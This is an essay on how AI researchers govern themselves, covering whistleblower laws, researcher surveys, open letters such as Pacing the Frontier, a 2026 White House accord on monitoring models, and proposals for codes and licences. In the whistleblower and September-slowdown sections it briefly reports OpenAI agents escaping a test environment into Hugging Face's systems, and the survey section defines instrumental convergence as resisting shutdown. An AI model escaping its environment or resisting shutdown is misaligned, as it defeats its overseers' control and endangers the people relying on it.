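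Case reports can show how a board fails. Managers can overrule its advice, as at Axon, and staff can reverse a decision that directors had the legal right to make, as at OpenAI. These reports cannot show how often either happens. Conferences and Stanford's review panel publish how many projects they examined and how many they changed. Companies could publish the same counts without describing any product, and a regulator could check them confidentially.

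### Protection without tenure

Employees who object inside a company have no equivalent of tenure, so their main legal protection is whistleblower law. In the United States this mostly covers people who report illegal conduct by their employer, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers come from conduct that is legal. Three sets of rules deal with AI more directly.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US federal law |
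|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Explicitly cover breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Before Congress, not yet passed in August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees, with wider protection for those who handle safety risks | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff | Employees; one version adds contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of the law; catastrophic risks | Breaches of EU law | Breaches of the law; a "substantial and specific" danger |
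| Public statements | Not covered | Covered in some urgent cases | Mainly covers reports to officials or inside the company |

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It forbids them from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. It also forbids contracts that would prevent such a report (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. Companies with yearly revenue above $500 million must also give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, reply to them monthly and tell their directors about the concerns every quarter.

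The definitions are narrow. The danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model helping with weapons such as biological ones, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping control. The legal research group LawAI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count, however large. It adds that it is unclear which employees count as safety staff. However, any employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, including a false public statement by a large company about catastrophic risk.

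Contractors get no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for danger. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts covered both contractors and board members. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A lawsuit is the greater threat, but lawyers disagree about what a whistleblower could win. LawAI expects damages to be available, whereas Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the law does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that had publicly crossed the 10²⁶ threshold.

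It is also unclear what officials would do with a report. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken, and California's emergency-services office, which receives incident reports from companies, has no clear power to make those companies change anything.

The EU rules cover more people and give them a specialised reporting channel. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025 and began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to report what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. Staff can go public in some situations,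 such as when there is an urgent public interest or a risk of retaliation, according to Koivula and Koch.

Most frontier AI researchers work in the United States, where the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel helps them less. They can use it, but the EU protects people from retaliation only if their contracts fall under EU law. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) suggests that some Americans might get protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission if their information shows that a company misled its shareholders. AIWI supports AI whistleblowers and advised the EU on the channel. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, also outside the EU, but British law has since the late 1990s protected employees who report a danger to anyone's health or safety.

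Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring them to identify a broken law or estimate the number of likely deaths. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

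In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

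None of these laws would have helped the best-known dissenters much. Gebru's paper and Cunningham's economic research were ordinary scholarship and revealed no crime or specific danger. Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, but SB 53 protects warnings to officials and colleagues. Axon's board members were outside advisers who had already published their objection. Tenure would have protected a professor in the first three cases, because it covers research and public speech whether or not anyone is in danger.

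Tenure also protects people earlier, because the hearing comes before the dismissal, whereas a company can dismiss an employee at once and defend itself in court later. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Colleagues could not easily tell which account was true, so anyone with similar doubts about a product had to decide whether to voice them without knowing whether she had been dismissed for hers.

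## Surveys, open letters and proposals from AI researchers

Employees risk less by answering a survey or signing a letter with a thousand colleagues than by objecting to a product on their own. Surveys and letters are also the most direct evidence of what AI researchers want from their own community.

### Prepublication review in 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers about prepublication review in autumn 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full version of GPT-2. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and offered one respondent in ten a $250 gift card. Only 524 people, or 17 per cent, answered at least part of the survey.

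Of the AI researchers surveyed, 59 per cent supported "pre-publication review" for "work that has some chance of adverse impact". While 84 per cent thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model. Sharing the methods but not the trained model was roughly OpenAI's approach to GPT-2 at the time.

In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59 per cent of respondents, or about a tenth of everyone contacted, backed prepublication review by research institutions. This leaves open who the reviewers would be and whether an author could appeal. Google's internal check on Timnit Gebru's paper, a year after the survey, was also a prepublication review. The low response rate is another reason for caution, since people who care about governance are more likely to answer.

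Respondents also rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored highest, above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the Partnership on AI 1.89. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public. Zhang and colleagues point out that the most trusted bodies play a fairly small part in developing or managing AI.

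In a survey of AI researchers, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly. Google's staff had faced a milder version of this choice in 2018 over Project Maven, a contract to analyse video for the US Department of Defense. More than 3,000 employees signed a petition against it. About a dozen reportedly resigned, far fewer than the survey answers would suggest, but Google still let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI weapons. It dropped the pledge in 2025.

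### What newer surveys add

In a 2019 survey, 68 per cent of respondents wanted the field to give safety research higher priority. The figure was similar, at 70 per cent, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues in 2023, with a response rate of 15 per cent. The 2023 respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

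The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs the AAAI conference, surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, for a report it published in March 2025. Seventy per cent opposed halting research aimed at human-level AI until researchers could guarantee that it was safe and controllable, but 82 per cent thought that such systems should be publicly owned even if private companies developed them.

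In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which suggests that most researchers now accept some responsibility for them. But only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. If this small sample is representative, many researchers who would sit on a review panel for such risks do not know one of the basic arguments about them.

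Researchers are less keen on openness when it exposes their own failures. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) surveyed more than 2,000 people. About 70 per cent thought publishing rejected papers with their authors' names could deter careless AI-written submissions, but only 27 per cent supported publishing rejected papers. Respondents' biggest worry was that reviewers at the next conference would hold the earlier rejection against a paper. Nishi and colleagues' proposal to make ethics flags follow a paper would meet the same resistance, although keeping the flag confidential should help.

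The largest recent survey asked scientists in general about using AI rather than building it. Castellacci and colleagues cite its results from 6,215 researchers, 85 per cent of whom wanted regulatory guidance. About 59 per cent wanted it from supranational institutions, a result similar to the 2019 trust scores. Castellacci and colleagues would also keep professional norms, because these adapt to each field more easily than central rules do.

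These surveys all covered authors, academics or scientists at large. None polled a representative sample of the people who build frontier models, whose views are easier to find in the letters they sign.

### Principles, a pause and a right to warn

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, invited more than 100 researchers, executives and scholars to the Asilomar conference centre, where biologists had met in 1975. The participants drew up 23 voluntary principles, keeping only those that at least 90 per cent of them supported. Thousands of people have since signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI.

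The Asilomar principles call on AI teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and they call for strict control of AI systems that improve themselves. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether a signatory had broken a principle. California's legislature endorsed the list in 2018, but companies remained free to interpret it for themselves.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticise the principles' vague wording and the process that produced them. They argue that invitation-only meetings let the people who develop a technology set the terms of debate, leaving the public and regulators to react. They also recall a meeting in 2000 where scientists, lawyers and ethicists concluded that the model of the original 1975 Asilomar conference no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. That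 objection applies even more to AI, where company executives helped to write the principles. Blue and Hogan are less convincing when they describe the 2017 meeting as largely about ways to avoid regulation, since one of the session questions they quote was how to update laws and treaties to keep pace with AI.

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no company announced a pause in response. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical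 dangers and neglected harms that AI was already causing.

The pause letter asked companies to give something up, and most of its signatories did not work for those companies. In June 2024 a group of insiders made a request that would have cost much less. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people with Google DeepMind experience signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and all four of the current OpenAI employees did so anonymously. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

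1. Not to use contracts to stop criticism over risks, or take away someone's shares for it.
2. To give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. To support a culture of open criticism.
4. Not to punish staff who disclose confidential information about risks publicly after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had by then stopped enforcing former staff's lifelong promises not to criticise the company. California's SB 53 later made part of the second request law. Companies had most reason to refuse the fourth, which would have protected staff who go public.

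### Pacing the Frontier

By July 2026, far more insiders were signing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it.

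The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone, since a rival could take the lead. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government became involved.

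The following week the White House met leading AI companies, who agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. The framework came from an order President Trump gave in June, before the letter appeared, so the letter did not cause it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that smaller companies were unhappy. A rule that only the largest companies have seen can favour them, even unintentionally.

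### The September slowdown

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei then published an essay calling on companies to pace the frontier. Within a day, leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him, according to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin attributes the sudden concern to the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems, an Anthropic report on attempts to use its models for bioweapons research, and the accumulation of warnings. The July letter was one of those warnings, but it is impossible to say how much it contributed.

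Anthropic committed to one step without waiting for rivals. It promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). This is close to what Fudenberg and Koh recommended. Such access also does little to slow a company down, which may be why Anthropic could promise it alone.

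Amodei ranked the possible agreements between governments by difficulty. A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be harder still. The July letter had been about this last problem.

The companies' own plans gave them a reason not to slow down. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing public share sales at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. But Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale, and on 28 September the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. So companies sometimes hold back alone, at least when they can see a specific problem in a product. Slowing research before anything has gone wrong means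 losing ground to rivals for a benefit that is hard to see.

### A morally binding accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

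1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

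The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the four layers have each company check itself or deal with an auditor. Only the meetings bring rivals together, and they give no company the power to inspect another. The July signatories had wanted the tools to limit the pace of development, but none of the four layers does so.

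Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The companies were already taking some of the promised steps, and on the same day Trump said the government would not limit AI's development. According to the text, turning the steps into law might make sense over time.

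Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution, objects that the September accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In June, the heads of AI companies had offered the G7 governments a standard-setting scheme in which companies and governments would share oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept if both they and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. The September accord gave civil society no role and did not make its commitments enforceable.

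Juan Londoño takes a more favourable view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. The best argument for this view is that an outside auditor and a board committee create records that a later law or lawsuit could use. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme required less checking than this in its early years. But if each company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient that Arthur Andersen had.

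### Norms at work, or at their limit?

The five appeals differ in whom they addressed and in what the signatories could withhold.

| Appeal | Addressed to | What signatories put at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | AI researchers and companies | Nothing | Wide endorsement, no enforcement |
| Google petition, 2018 | Their own managers | Their labour, in a few cases | Google let the contract lapse |
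| Pause letter, 2023 | All AI laboratories, then governments | Nothing | No company paused |
| Right to warn, 2024 | AI companies | Their careers, for those who gave their names | Partial protection in law |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | The US government | Nothing | Leaders endorsed a slowdown; the accord set no pace |

Someone who thinks collegial norms are working can point to how quickly opinion changed. In 2024 current OpenAI staff would sign a warning only anonymously, and two years later the company's chief scientist signed one under his own name. Schulman said he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge. That means each researcher knows that others see the danger, and knows that those others know this about their peers too. An agreement between rivals needs that kind of knowledge, and a letter is an easy way to create it.

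None of the July 2026 signatories promised to act if the US government refused. They could have threatened to withhold their labour, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. Some signatories ran the companies and could have ordered a modest slowdown or the design work that Schulman wanted. They turned to the government instead, which suggests that they did not trust their rivals, or perhaps their own employers, to keep a promise among themselves.

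Doctors, lawyers and nuclear operators also depend on the state, so turning to it is not in itself a failure of self-governance. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, sees the July letter as part of a shift from voluntary commitments to formal governance. A profession usually asks the state for authority over its own members, while the signatories asked the government to help build controls on the whole industry. Their letter shows that peers can agree on a danger and make it respectable to say so, but it also suggests that the signatories do not expect peer pressure to restrain a company.

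### Could conferences build a consensus?

Some researchers want to strengthen the profession's own institutions. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, distinguishes three tasks in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025): producing evidence, summarising it, and working out what experts agree on. AI researchers produce plenty of evidence, and the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio with 96 experts, summarises it. Bommasani thinks nobody works out what experts agree on, and that NeurIPS should do so because it attracts more than 16,000 people and has a strong reputation.

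His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors with a balance of regions and disciplines. The authors reach agreement by discussion instead of voting, and use standard terms for how likely each finding is. Where they cannot agree, they describe the competing views in the report. Outsiders review every draft. NeurIPS could copy much of this process. A NeurIPS statement about which tests of a dangerous ability are reliable would give auditors a better standard than each company's own.

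Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, that many attendees work in the industry, and that the make-up of its leadership is also a concern. He thinks the conference could manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review, where rules stop reviewers from judging their colleagues' papers. Those rules would help little if most of the experts on a question had worked for the same few companies.

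Speed is a harder problem, because AI models go out of date within months and the IPCC has published only six main reports in 37 years. A conference would need to issue short statements on narrow questions, and could probably agree on fewer than policymakers want. The 2025 Asilomar meeting, which produced 27 separate entreaties, shows how hard it is to agree on a wide agenda. A clear consensus would inform decisions, but companies and governments would still make them.

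### Does a code of conduct change decisions?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computer scientists, revised its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The new version obliges members to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and says that whistleblowing may be necessary if their leaders do not act.

In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the ACM's code of ethics affects decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* they gave 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and asked what they would do. They told some participants to consider the code, and those participants' answers did not differ detectably from the control group's.

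The experiment could have missed a small effect. If half of the 168 participants were in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question. The decisions were also hypothetical, with no manager or deadline. That probably makes the result more discouraging, because doing the right thing is easy in a questionnaire. The experiment is good evidence that giving people a code does little by itself, and the Asilomar AI Principles were a code of this kind.

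A code might do more if someone enforced it. The experiment did not test penalties, discussion of the code among colleagues, or a code that gives employees grounds to refuse an order. The National Society of Professional Engineers, for example, requires engineers to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority when their judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life. Engineers who stay silent can face a disciplinary board. The ACM can expel members, but people can train frontier models without being members.

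AI conferences could enforce a code more effectively than the ACM, because many researchers still want to publish. ICML's rejection of 497 papers whose authors had broken its reviewing rules shows that organisers will punish misconduct they can prove. They would find it much harder to prove that a researcher had rushed a safety test inside a company.

### The case for and against a licence

A licence would give AI researchers a sanction against their peers, which they now lack. It would also strengthen the position of an employee who refuses an unsafe order, because obeying would risk the employee's right to work, and any licensed replacement would face the same risk.

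Computer scientists have considered licensing before. In 1999 the ACM opposed licensing software engineers, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. Texas had begun licensing them the year before, and in 2013 the US engineering boards introduced a national exam. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and the boards withdrew it in 2019. Employers did not require the licence, and many US states exempt engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products. An AI licence with the same exemption would exempt nearly everyone at a frontier company.

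A compulsory licence would shut people out. Exams and degree requirements take time and money, which hurts researchers from poorer backgrounds and from countries whose qualifications the board does not recognise. Self-taught researchers would also have trouble. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who signed the July letter, has no university degree. Students such as Connor Leahy, who rebuilt GPT-2, and independent researchers who test company models for flaws would need a licence or an exemption. Excluding the independent researchers would remove some of the industry's best critics. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared US states with and without licensing for the same occupations, and estimated in 2019 that licensing reduces the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent.

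Some people worried about the pace of AI might welcome a smaller workforce, but companies could respond by giving more of the work to AI agents, which hold no licence. A shortage of licensed researchers would favour the companies that can pay them most. The industry might also capture the board, because most people who know enough to set an exam on frontier training work for the companies whose staff would take it. They could write requirements that suit their employers and burden newcomers.

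A narrower licence would avoid much of this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the individuals who operate a reactor's controls, but not everyone who studies nuclear physics. A board could likewise license only the few people who approve a very large training run or the release of the resulting model, leaving students and outside critics alone. Those people would be senior staff with valuable shares in the company, so the board would have to be willing to end the career of someone like a chief scientist. It would also have to rely on outside evaluators, or on colleagues prepared to report their boss, to learn what happened inside the company.
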